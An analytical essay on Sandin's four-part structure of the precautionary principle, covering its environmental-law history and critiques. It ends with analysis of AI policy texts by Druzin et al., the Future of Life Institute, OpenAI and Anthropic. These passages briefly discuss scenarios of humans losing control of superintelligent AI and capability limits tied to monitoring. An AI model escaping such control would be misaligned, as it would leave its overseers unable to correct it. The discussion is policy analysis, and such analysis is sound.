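# Per Sandin's four dimensions of the precautionary principle, applied to AI

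## The precautionary principle and Sandin's four dimensions

The precautionary principle is a family of principles which hold that people may, or should, take measures against a possible harm without waiting for scientific proof. It began in environmental and health policy and now appears in international declarations, national statutes and the treaties of the European Union. People also invoke it in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Its versions differ so much that two people who both endorse the principle may agree on very little. In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin proposed a way to compare them. He argued that most versions have the same four parts and differ in the content of those parts.

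### From German law to Rio and Wingspread

Writers have found precursors to the principle in proverbs and the Hippocratic oath, but it first entered law in West Germany. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces it back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. The German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, means roughly "foresight planning". According to Ahteensuu's *In Dubio Pro Natura?* (2008), lawmakers first wrote it into the rules on air and water protection, and it soon became a fundamental principle of German environmental law. In 1984 the West German interior ministry said that *Vorsorge* involved avoiding damage to the natural world in advance, detecting dangers early through research, acting before science had reached a conclusive understanding, and developing cleaner technology in every sector of the economy. It was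 thus as much a programme for managing an industrial economy as a rule for cases of scientific uncertainty. O'Riordan and Cameron, in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), also find much more than foresight in the German concept, including an ethical responsibility towards natural systems and an admission that human understanding is fallible.

The precautionary principle departed from earlier practice, in which regulators usually waited for conclusive evidence that an activity did damage before restricting it. Asbestos is a standard example of the harm that waiting could cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

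The idea passed from Germany into international agreements. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in 1982, and Ahteensuu thinks it may be the first official text to contain the principle, though it does not use the term. Under the Charter, the proponents of a risky activity must show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and the activity should not go ahead if nobody fully understands its potential adverse effects. In 1987, ministers meeting on the protection of the North Sea endorsed "a precautionary approach" by name.

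Two later wordings have become the standard examples. The earlier one is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The English text has "precautionary approach" where the Swedish has the word for "precautionary principle". Some lawyers have treated the difference as important, but most academic authors use the two terms interchangeably.

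The other wording came from a private meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought together some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists to define the principle. The resulting Wingspread Statement calls for "precautionary measures" whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also covers the burden of proof and how authorities should reach their decisions.

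### The complaint that the principle is too vague

Critics complained early about wordings of this kind. In 1991 the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky wrote that the principle was "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard". He objected that its formulations differed so radically over what triggers precaution and what measures should follow that one could hardly speak of a single principle. Five years later Gray and Bewers made a similar complaint about a version for marine pollution. They found its logic unclear and its key terms undefined. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which put the principle into European environmental policy, did not define it either. A regulator dealing with a suspect chemical cannot tell from the words "precautionary measures" whether to ban it, label it or order more tests.

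Sandin and colleagues concede much of this. Defenders of the principle might reply that rival rules, such as "only perform those risk reductions that are scientifically justified", need just as much spelling out. Sandin and colleagues consider this a weak defence because it gives no reason to prefer precaution to the rival rules, and because those rules have been in use long enough for guidance documents and court decisions to partly make up for the missing definitions. They answer instead that people can write more precise versions of the precautionary principle, and they refer to Sandin's 1999 paper for the method.

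That paper, *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle*, appeared in the journal *Human and Ecological Risk Assessment*, and Sandin reused it as an essay in his licentiate thesis, *The precautionary principle* (2002), at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. According to the thesis abstract, the paper was meant to provide an "analytical apparatus" for finding an authoritative formulation, in a format that people negotiating over the principle could use. Sandin worked from existing formulations in national and international law and in wider policy debate. Garnett and Parsons (2017) put their number at 19 in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. Sandin (2004) describes them in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* only as "several definitions", some of them "strikingly vague".

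### The if-clause

Sandin found that different versions of the principle share a common structure, a conditional with four parts: if a threat exists (1) and is uncertain (2), then action of some kind (3) is "mandatory" (4). He calls the four numbered parts the threat, uncertainty, action and command dimensions. Threat and uncertainty together form the condition that triggers the principle, while action and command form the response.

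The words in the slots are placeholders. This matters most for "mandatory", which stands for any degree of force that a version of the principle might attach to its measures. Sandin and colleagues turn each slot into a question that anyone making a precautionary claim must answer before it can be applied: what types of hazard it covers, what level of evidence it requires, what types of measure it recommends, and with what force.

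Sandin attributes this structure to many versions of the principle, but not to all. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not fit it, because it rules out an argument for delay without prescribing any action. Sandin calls such versions argumentative, as opposed to prescriptive. Its phrases can still show how drafters word a single dimension. Ahteensuu, who works with a closely related scheme, has collected phrases from other official texts, which vary separately in strength and precision. Strength is how much a version demands and how easily a situation triggers it. Precision is how exactly the wording of a dimension specifies what falls under it.

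### The threat dimension

The threat dimension of a precautionary claim specifies which possible harms the claim covers, including who or what could be harmed, and how serious those harms must be.

Rio's "serious or irreversible damage" is a fairly weak version of the threat dimension, since many harms fall short of it. Wingspread's "threats of harm to human health or the environment" is much stronger. As Garnett and Parsons point out, it adds human health and drops the requirement that harm be severe, so on its face a mild and reversible harm would qualify.

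Neither phrase is very exact, and the World Charter's "potential adverse effects" is vaguer than both. The North Sea ministers provide a better contrast because they changed their wording between meetings. In 1987 they referred to "the most dangerous substances", which doesn't specify how dangerous a substance must be to count. In 1990 they referred to substances that are "persistent, toxic and liable to bioaccumulate", meaning long-lived poisons that build up in living tissue. A chemist can test a compound for those properties, although somebody still has to choose the cut-off values.

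Sandin later gave another reason to be exact. People take precautions against particular undesirable outcomes, and a measure that guards against one outcome may cause another. Suppose regulators replace chemicals that may damage the nervous system with less neurotoxic ones, and the substitutes turn out to cause more cancer. The replacement was precautionary with respect to nerve damage but not cancer. Sandin therefore proposes that anyone who presents a measure as precautionary should state explicitly and precisely which outcome it is supposed to prevent. He admits that this does not eliminate trade-offs between risks, but it does make clear which risks people have chosen to consider, a choice that participants in these debates often overlook.

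### The uncertainty dimension

For the uncertainty dimension, the speaker has to specify how much evidence of the threat, short of proof, is enough to trigger action.

The North Sea declarations again show the contrast. In 1987 the ministers contemplated action "before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". This is a weak filling, because the evidence for a link could be good and still fall short of absolute clarity. In 1990 they committed themselves to act "even when there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Ahteensuu takes this to mean that no evidence of the link is necessary, which would make the filling about as strong as possible. The words could also mean, more mildly, that some evidence exists but does not amount to proof.

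Most of these phrases are ambiguous for the same reason. "Lack of full scientific certainty" and "not fully established" describe the evidence a regulator does *not* need, without specifying the minimum a regulator does need. Sandin and colleagues report that the formulations reviewed in 1999 did not specify the required degree of evidence, and they call such specifications essential to applying the principle. One exception they cite is the Swedish chemicals legislation of 1985, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautionary measures. This standard is imprecise, but a court can interpret it, and Sandin and colleagues doubt that it is harder to interpret than "full scientific proof".

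There is also an upper limit on how strong the evidence can be. Sandin and colleagues note that once it is conclusive, measures against the harm are prevention and no longer precaution. In Sandin's example, an aerobatics pilot who wears a parachute but expects not to need it is taking a precaution, while someone who wears one to jump from 13,000 feet is not, because the outcome without it is all but certain. Scientists have likewise pointed out that the measures against TBT, a compound in ship paint that harmed marine snails, were not precautionary, however useful, because the authorities acted only after the damage had been extensively documented.

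Authors disagree about what kinds of doubt belong between those limits. In his analysis of precautionary action, Sandin includes cases where we can assign probabilities to the outcomes, cases where we know the outcomes but not their probabilities, and cases where we do not know all the outcomes. He excludes only harms that are certain or highly probable. Ahteensuu is stricter and holds that the principle does not apply once objective probabilities are available. If accident statistics firmly support a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the case could call for precaution on Sandin's account, but on Ahteensuu's it is a matter for ordinary risk management.

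### The action dimension

The action dimension specifies what to do about the threat. Ahteensuu lists bans, phase-outs, moratoria, testing before a product reaches the market, labelling, and requests for more information before an activity proceeds. Anyone invoking the principle has to say which of these measures they want and what it should apply to.

The World Charter prescribes a strong action, that the activities "should not proceed". Rio's "cost-effective measures" is weaker, since it excludes anything whose cost is out of proportion to what it achieves. The Charter's phrase is also more precise, because an observer can tell whether an activity has stopped, whereas two economists may disagree about whether a measure is cost-effective. A weak requirement can also be precise. For example, a duty to label a product demands little of its maker, and an inspector can easily check it.

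Wingspread's "precautionary measures" is the vaguest phrase of the group. It is nearly circular, since it defines precaution as taking precautions. In 2004 Sandin tried to give the expression some content by asking what makes an action precautionary in ordinary speech, and he arrived at three conditions. The agent must intend to prevent the undesirable outcome, must not believe that the outcome is certain or highly probable without the action, and must have good reasons for these beliefs about the threat and for thinking that the action will help. Sandin gives the example of a factory worker who dances at the gates each morning to appease the spirits in a hazardous chemical. The worker is sincere, but the dance fails the third condition and so is not a precaution. A regulator cannot use the test to decide which measure to choose, but can use it to rule out measures that nobody has good reason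 to expect to work, even when the threat is real.

### The command dimension

The command dimension is how strongly a claim calls for the action, on a scale from permitting it to requiring it.

Ahteensuu, citing the 1999 paper, notes that formulations often differ on whether precautionary measures are justified or obligatory. The "justified" version is weak because a government that does nothing has not violated the principle, although it can no longer excuse itself by saying it had no right to act. The treaties that the lawyer André Nollkaemper criticised in 1996 are at the strong end. As he read them, measures to erase a risk become "mandatory" once somebody has identified a risk of a certain size.

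"Merely permitted" and "mandatory" are at opposite ends of the scale of strength, but both are precise. The common "should" is imprecise because it can express a legal duty, a moral duty or firm advice. The North Sea ministers' wording, an approach "which may require action", is even less precise because it leaves open when action is required.

Much disagreement about precaution concerns this dimension, even when the participants appear to be arguing about science. Sandin's example is the claim that we do not know whether genetically modified crops are safe and should therefore prohibit them. One critic may argue that we do know, while another may accept that we don't but deny that this is a reason for prohibition. Sandin thinks a normative discussion of the principle should address the second objection, which no further crop trial would answer.

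### Wingspread in four parts

The central sentence of the Wingspread Statement is Sandin's own example of the if-clause at work. It divides as follows.

| Dimension | Wingspread's words | What a regulator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" | How serious the harm must be |
| Uncertainty | "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established" | How much evidence must already exist |
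| Action | "precautionary measures" | Which measures, and at what cost |
| Command | "should" | Whether this is a duty or advice |

Unlike the Rio Declaration, which is at least addressed to states, the sentence also doesn't specify who must act. None of the four questions would have prompted its drafters to do so.

The rest of the Statement fits the form less well. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. Garnett and Parsons treat this as part of how the Statement handles evidence, and some of it does fit the uncertainty slot, because if a company has to show that its product is safe, missing evidence counts against the company. But a burden of proof also determines who must carry out the studies and pay for them, which the if-clause doesn't cover. The Statement also requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who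 may be affected, and it requires examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing. These are rules about how to reach a decision, and the organisers considered them part of the principle itself. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists the key elements as acting in the face of uncertainty, exploring alternatives, shifting the burden of proof and using democratic processes, and the if-clause captures only the first of these.

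Ahteensuu has a related objection. He finds Sandin's scheme useful for comparing formulations, though he would rather speak of thresholds and responses than of dimensions. His more serious point is that some people understand the principle as a guide to how scientists should look for threats and assess them. On that view, precaution might mean testing a chemical for more kinds of harm, or over a longer period, before anyone asks whether to restrict it. Sandin's clause doesn't cover this earlier work because it starts from a threat that somebody has already identified.

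## How the four dimensions fix a principle's strength

### The weakest phrase

A version of the precautionary principle may be worded strongly in one dimension and weakly in another. Sandin claimed in his 1999 paper that the dimension with the weakest phrase determines the strength of the whole principle.

Suppose a statute says that on any suspicion of any harm, a total ban "may be considered". Its threat, uncertainty and action dimensions are as strong as possible, because any harm counts, a bare suspicion is enough evidence, and no action goes further than a total ban. But the statute requires nothing, because an authority can never consider a ban, or consider one for five minutes and drop the idea, without breaking the rule.

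A principle is stronger when the action it calls for is more restrictive and the command is more binding, so a ban is stronger than a label and "must" is stronger than "may". It is also stronger when it sets lower thresholds in the threat and uncertainty dimensions. A rule that covers mild harms applies to more cases than a rule for catastrophes only, and a rule that needs only a suspicion takes effect sooner than one that waits for repeated experiments. Adding "catastrophic and irreversible damage" to a rule makes it weaker, even though the phrase sounds forceful, because most harms fall short of that description.

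### Testing the claim

Some notation helps to test Sandin's claim. It is a reconstruction and not Sandin's own. Write a version of the principle as P(t, e, a, c), meaning: when the possible harm is at least t and the evidence for it is at least e, take action a with force c. The letters stand for positions in an order and need not be numbers. One version is at least as strong as another if it is at least as strong in all four places:

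t₁ ≤ t₂, e₁ ≤ e₂, a₁ ≥ a₂ and c₁ ≥ c₂

Every case that triggers the second version then also triggers the first, which calls for at least as much action with at least as much force. Three invented rules illustrate the limits of this ordering.

| Rule | Threat | Evidence | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serious harm | Reasonable scientific grounds | Ban | Must |
| B | Any harm | Reasonable scientific grounds | Warning label | Must |
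| C | Serious harm | Reasonable scientific grounds | Warning label | Must |

Rule A is stronger than C because it bans products that C only requires to be labeled. Rule B is stronger than C because it also covers mild harms. But A and B can't be ranked. B is stricter about a cream that may cause a mild rash, because it requires a label and A requires nothing. For a suspected carcinogen, A is stricter, because it bans the product while B only requires a label. Deciding which rule is stronger overall would require a way to weigh many extra labels against a few bans, which the four dimensions don't provide.

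Sandin's weakest-phrase claim has the same problem. Finding the weakest of four phrases requires comparing a threat phrase with an action phrase, and it is hard to say whether "serious harm" is weaker than "warning label". Even where people agree, the claim is too coarse. If the label is the weakest phrase in both B and C, the claim implies that the two rules are equally strong, although B puts labels on a great many products that C leaves alone.

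Sandin's claim does hold when a single phrase makes the rule require nothing. That phrase could be "may be considered", a demand for full proof, a threat so extreme that nothing qualifies, or an action that amounts to carrying on as before. Strengthening the other three phrases wouldn't make such a rule require anything. The four-place ordering is misleading here because it ranks "may consider a ban on any suspicion" above "may consider a ban on strong evidence", although neither requires anything. The weakest-phrase claim therefore helps find loopholes, but it doesn't measure the strength of rules that have none.

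Sometimes two versions of the principle can't be ranked even on a single dimension. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, split the Wingspread wording into one rule for the environment and another for human health. The two can conflict, for instance over genetically modified crops that might relieve hunger but damage ecosystems. Neither rule has the stronger threat phrase, because they protect different things.

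### What precision adds, and what it may cost

A rule that contains an imprecise phrase has no definite strength until someone defines the phrase. For example, "serious harm" might begin at a week in hospital or at a thousand deaths, so two ministers who sign the same rule may each believe it requires something different.

Sandin and colleagues respond to the charge of vagueness with the four questions that the if-clause raises, but they describe answering them as only a first step towards making the principle usable. They expect officials and courts to do some of the remaining work. They cite a 2000 European Commission communication, which said that practical experience and judicial review were giving the authorities an "ever-better handle" on the principle, and they call the communication a modest step.

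In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson published a similar analysis. As Turner and Hartzell report it, every version of the principle has a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a suggested remedy, and changing what goes into each produces different versions. These correspond to Sandin's threat, uncertainty and action dimensions. Manson's scheme has no separate place for Sandin's fourth dimension, command, which is useful for judging strength. Without it, someone could record the invented statute as "any harm, any suspicion, total ban" and miss that it binds nobody.

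Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it less plausible. They try to repair the Wingspread sentence, first by placing the duty on whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity, but then it is unclear whether a shopper who buys unlabelled genetically modified food is a contributor. Next they require the measures that the agent judges most effective. But the less evidence a rule needs before it applies, the less anyone will know about what causes the harm, and therefore about what would prevent it. They then try requiring the most cost-effective measures, to prevent excessive precaution, but identifying those measures seems to need the kind of cost-benefit analysis that many supporters of the principle wanted to avoid.

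The difficulty about effective measures matters most for Sandin's scheme, because it shows that the four dimensions are not independent. A low evidence requirement limits which actions a principle can sensibly prescribe, but it doesn't rule out every precise one. Turner and Hartzell themselves distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, and repairing it afterwards. A regulator can order a company to stop selling a chemical without knowing how it does its damage, whereas choosing the right filter or dose limit takes some understanding of the mechanism. Blunt measures are therefore easier to specify on weak evidence, though they are often expensive if the suspicion turns out to be false. This is a drawback of precision, but it doesn't show that every precise version of the principle is implausible.

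### Argumentative and prescriptive versions

The rules compared so far all prescribe or at least permit some action. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the standard argumentative version of the precautionary principle, only bars an argument for delay, which is why Sandin and colleagues describe it as a "restriction on dialogue".

The word "shall" in Rio restricts the use of an argument and doesn't require anyone to take a measure. This is easy to miss because Rio appears to fit the if-clause. It mentions a threat, a lack of certainty and a type of measure, so someone filling in the four slots mechanically would record "shall" as a mandatory command. Turner and Hartzell point out that a person who takes no precautions complies fully with Rio, provided that they don't justify this by citing scientific uncertainty. A government could refuse to cut pollution because it would rather spend the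 money on roads, without violating Principle 15. The opening sentence of Principle 15 does require states to apply the precautionary approach widely, but it doesn't specify any measures either.

Some authors call argumentative and prescriptive versions "weak" and "strong". Sandin and colleagues reject these labels because the difference is "one of kind rather than degree". The notation supports their view. Suppose Rio's drafters had replaced "serious or irreversible damage" with "any damage", and had barred people from citing even a total lack of evidence as a reason for delay. Rio would then exclude more arguments but still not call for any action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rio as making a weaker claim than Wingspread. This is fair if it means only that Rio requires less of governments, but stronger wording in the same places would not turn one into the other.

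Sandin and colleagues think an argumentative version of the principle achieves very little. It mainly rules out arguments from ignorance, which most philosophers already regard as fallacies. These arguments infer that something is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise thinks the Rio formulation is close to a truism, since no reasonable decision rule would wait for full certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious damage. Both judgements may underrate how politically useful it is to rule out a bad argument that people actually make. Turner and Hartzell suppose that Rio's drafters had in mind sceptics about global warming who wanted to postpone regulation until all the evidence was in.

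The distinction also helps in reading policy statements. According to Sandin and colleagues, the European Chemical Industry Council adopted a prescriptive version in a 1995 position paper and an argumentative one in 1999. An organisation can therefore keep endorsing "the precautionary principle" after it stops endorsing any duty to act.

### The charge of absolutism

A rule with the strongest possible phrase in every place is at the opposite extreme from an empty rule. Sandin gives an example: "If an action might lead to damage, then the action must be avoided." Wearing a bow tie to a party might, through some bizarre chain of causes, bring about the end of the world, but so might not wearing it, so the rule forbids both. Manson criticised a similar rule, the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Since any remedy could also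 lead to catastrophe, the principle counts against the very remedy it requires.

Critics have said that the precautionary principle itself is absolutist in this way. An association of Swedish fishermen, commenting on a proposed environmental code, feared that the principle would end all fishing. Sandin and colleagues illustrate the charge with an imaginary food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, which carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10¹⁹ over a 70-year life. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive ate it throughout their lives, the chance that it would cause even one case would be less than one in a billion. The critics say an adherent of the principle would still have to ban it, because cancer is a serious harm and manufacturers could make food almost as appealing without the additive.

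Sandin and colleagues reply that this misreads the principle. Acting without full scientific certainty is different from acting without any particular evidence, and they could not find an authoritative version that requires the latter. They suggest that drafters specify how much evidence a rule needs, with a phrase such as "scientifically supported strong suspicions". They also suggest a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a possible harm is ignored. The term comes from a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration used the idea to justify not obeying a law that banned every carcinogenic food additive, however small the risk.

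Sandin and colleagues offer the evidence requirement and the threshold as alternatives that can also be combined, but the two solve different problems. An evidence requirement prevents a ban on bow ties, because there is no evidence that they could destroy the world. It doesn't prevent a ban on the additive Orange No. 17. Scientists might have excellent evidence that the additive causes cancer in one case out of 10¹⁹, and a rule that required only strong evidence of a hazard would still apply. Only the threshold would prevent that ban. In the notation, e measures how good the evidence is, not how probable the harm is. A version with no minimum probability in any of its four dimensions can therefore be precise and still lead to absurd bans.

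Sandin and colleagues consider two objections to the threshold. The first is that it requires a quantitative risk assessment, which the precautionary principle was supposed to do without. They answer that a regulator needs to know only whether the probability is below the threshold, which is more than knowing that the harm is possible but much less than knowing its exact probability. The second is that some supporters of the principle want an alternative to risk-based decisions and will dislike the compromise. Sandin and colleagues accept that the threshold may make the principle less effective as rhetoric, but think it will probably make the principle easier to apply.

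Sandin and colleagues don't say where the line should be. They find problems both with using specific numbers, as some writers have proposed, and with ignoring any risk that scientists cannot detect, as others would. They expect only that a supporter of precaution will set the line lower than an opponent would.

### Precise rules can still be bad rules

Specifying all four dimensions makes clear what a rule requires, but not whether people should follow it. Stefánsson recommends using Sandin's work to make the principle more precise, but also proved in 2018 that two natural ways of avoiding absolutism face problems no matter where one sets the threshold.

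The proofs concern rules for choosing between risky policies. They assume that a decision-maker can judge some outcomes more likely than others, even without exact probabilities. They also assume that some increase in the risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting for a large enough improvement in ordinary goods. Stefánsson's example is AI research. Many scholars have warned that it could end in catastrophe, yet most people who know of the warnings still support it for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

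One way to avoid absolutism is to ignore small *differences* in risk. A regulator following this rule must prefer the policy less likely to end in catastrophe, but only when the gap in risk between the two policies is large enough. Suppose a factory can expand in a hundred steps, each of which slightly raises the chance of a disastrous leak but brings benefits that more than make up for it. The regulator prefers the factory after each step to the factory before it. But the gap in risk between the original factory and the final one is large, so the regulator must also prefer the original to the final one. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

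The other way is to ignore risks below a fixed *threshold*, as the de minimis reply does. This rule respects transitivity, but it can allow each of several risks separately and forbid them together. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a thousand chemicals each carry an independent risk of one in two million. A regulator who considers them one at a time can approve them all. But even if the chemicals don't interact, their combined risk is about one in two thousand, far above the threshold, so a regulator who considers them together must reject the whole set. Stefánsson argues that to avoid such conflicts, the regulator would have to consider at once every chemical for which anyone will ever seek approval, which nobody can do.

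A defender of the precautionary principle can respond to these results in several ways. The results don't apply where nobody can make even rough comparisons of likelihood, or where the principle guides procedure or belief rather than the choice of policies. A defender could also refuse all trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, though Stefánsson finds that position too implausible to take seriously. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle as a decision rule, takes the results to show which standard principles of decision theory a defender must give up. A defender could also let the threshold vary from case to case so that the conflicts never arise, but Stefánsson doubts that such a rule could give practical guidance.

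## What precautionary statements about AI say, part by part

Five recent texts about AI use the idea of precaution in different ways: a law article, a public appeal, part of a European code of practice, and announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI. None follows Sandin's if-clause, so the division into threat, uncertainty, action and command is this report's interpretation.

### A duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act against the threat of human extinction from AI. Their argument has a factual part and a legal part.

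The factual part starts from two ways advanced AI could go wrong. People might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and those systems might pursue their goals in ways nobody intended. If both happened at once, nobody could correct the mistake, so there may be only one chance to get it right. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about how likely this is, but "it is generally agreed that the risk is non-zero". They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They draw a comparison with the 1991 climate negotiations, where the spokesman for small island states said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and conclude that waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

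The legal part has three steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
2. It requires states to act and does not merely excuse them for acting.
3. The right to life in human rights treaties obliges states to protect people from uncertain but grave threats, including threats created by private companies.

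The article's footnotes show that the first step is contested. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as part of general international law, and at least one legal scholar confines the principle to the environment.

Druzin and colleagues support the second step by citing the "mandatory language" of the Rio Declaration. But Rio's "shall" only bars an excuse for delay, so it can't create a duty to regulate. Their other authorities are stronger. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed contractors must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage. This duty applies even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The United Nations Human Rights Committee wrote in 2019 that the right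 to life requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats".

In Sandin's form, the claim is that if AI threatens human extinction, and the risk is not zero, then states must regulate its development. The command is as strong as possible, but the threat dimension is weak in Sandin's sense because the threat is so specific and extreme that few harms qualify.

The action dimension is vague, which limits the strength of the claim. Druzin and colleagues say that the specific forms of regulation are beyond the scope of their article, but they describe a minimum, which is a continuing duty to assess the risks and a legal framework covering matters such as licensing and supervision. They also suggest keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects. That would be far more restrictive, but it depends on reversing the burden of proof, and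 they admit that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. Without that reversal, a state that requires companies to register their models and a state that bans the largest training runs could both claim to have done their duty.

### Can "non-zero" be an evidence threshold?

For the uncertainty dimension, a statement must specify a minimum amount of evidence, but "non-zero" describes a probability. Even as a minimum probability, it rules out only impossible events. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and one who puts it at one in a trillion both agree that it is non-zero, so we learn very little about AI from their agreement.

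It also doesn't favour regulation. AI might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so slowing it down carries a non-zero risk of extinction too. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle therefore applies here. A de minimis threshold would help, but Druzin and colleagues don't propose one.

They also conflate two of Sandin's dimensions. They write that because many leading experts are worried, "the level of alarm" meets Rio's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. But that threshold is about how bad the harm would be, and extinction meets it whether or not anyone is alarmed. Expert alarm is evidence that the harm might happen, so it should be judged against a standard of evidence.

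The court rulings they cite contain several such standards, all more demanding than "non-zero". One of the easiest to meet comes from the WTO's Appellate Body, which held that governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The AI researchers who warn of extinction surely qualify. However, this standard permits action without requiring it. It would help a state that had already restricted AI defend itself against a trade complaint.

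The rulings that impose duties apply a different test, such as "plausible indications" or reasonable foreseeability. In a case against Australia, the Human Rights Committee applied its test to threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, but the effects of rising seas are much better understood than a loss of control over AI. Druzin and colleagues could reply that warnings from many leading researchers, together with a detailed account of how control might fail, are plausible indications. That is a reasonable argument, and it doesn't rely on "non-zero". As it stands, their article better supports the claim that states may regulate AI for this reason than the claim that they must.

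### Limits on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

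The threat appears only in a paragraph accompanying that sentence, which lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to losses of freedom and human extinction. These differ greatly in severity, and a reader can't tell which would be enough to justify the ban. People who signed because of extinction might disagree with those who signed because of unemployment about when to lift it.

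The signatories reverse the uncertainty dimension by specifying how much evidence of safety would end a prohibition, but not how much evidence of danger would justify one. The World Charter for Nature treated activities with poorly understood effects similarly. Public buy-in is a different kind of condition because it is not evidence about harm. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still objected, the ban would remain, but the reason would be democratic consent rather than precaution. Like the democratic process in the Wingspread Statement, this condition falls outside the if-clause.

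A prohibition is a strong action, though its boundary is imprecise. The accompanying paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A developer could train ever more capable systems while claiming that each one fell short of "essentially all". The command is weaker than the action, because "We call for" is an appeal and doesn't specify who should impose the ban. If a legislature adopted the sentence as law, the command would become mandatory, and the definition of superintelligence would be the main limit on the statement's strength.

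In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also call for limits, but ones that change over time. They propose two principles for AI developers to share. One is to have "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

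The threat OpenAI's leaders describe is losing control of humanity's future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want limits strict enough to prevent this. Druzin and colleagues also write about control and alignment but judge this outcome differently. They consider an AI that people can't control but that still promotes human welfare to be "not ideal" but "not catastrophic", and the least bad of the possible failures.

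On uncertainty, the post offers little more than the word "may", and it uses a measure of capability in place of evidence about the threat. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea about a week earlier, suggesting that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until they reach some concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but didn't know what they would be.

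This numerical score is less precise than it looks because it depends on how a company's models divide up text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model predicts one at a time, and log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 120 units each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their averages are 1.2 and 0.8. The second model seems much closer to the limit, although it is no better at predicting the passage. Developers could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but a shared limit would have to specify the method.

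The larger gap is in the action dimension. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principles, since even a movable limit would stop a company until it had shown its safeguards. But it is accurate for now, because a limit can't stop a company until someone specifies where it is.

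The command is also weak. Both principles use "should", whereas elsewhere the post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Precaution with models that already exist

When Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety policy set capability thresholds, each linked to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company applied the third level, ASL-3, before establishing that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards and was adopting them "as a precautionary measure".

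The threat is narrow, since the relevant threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards are also meant to stop attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

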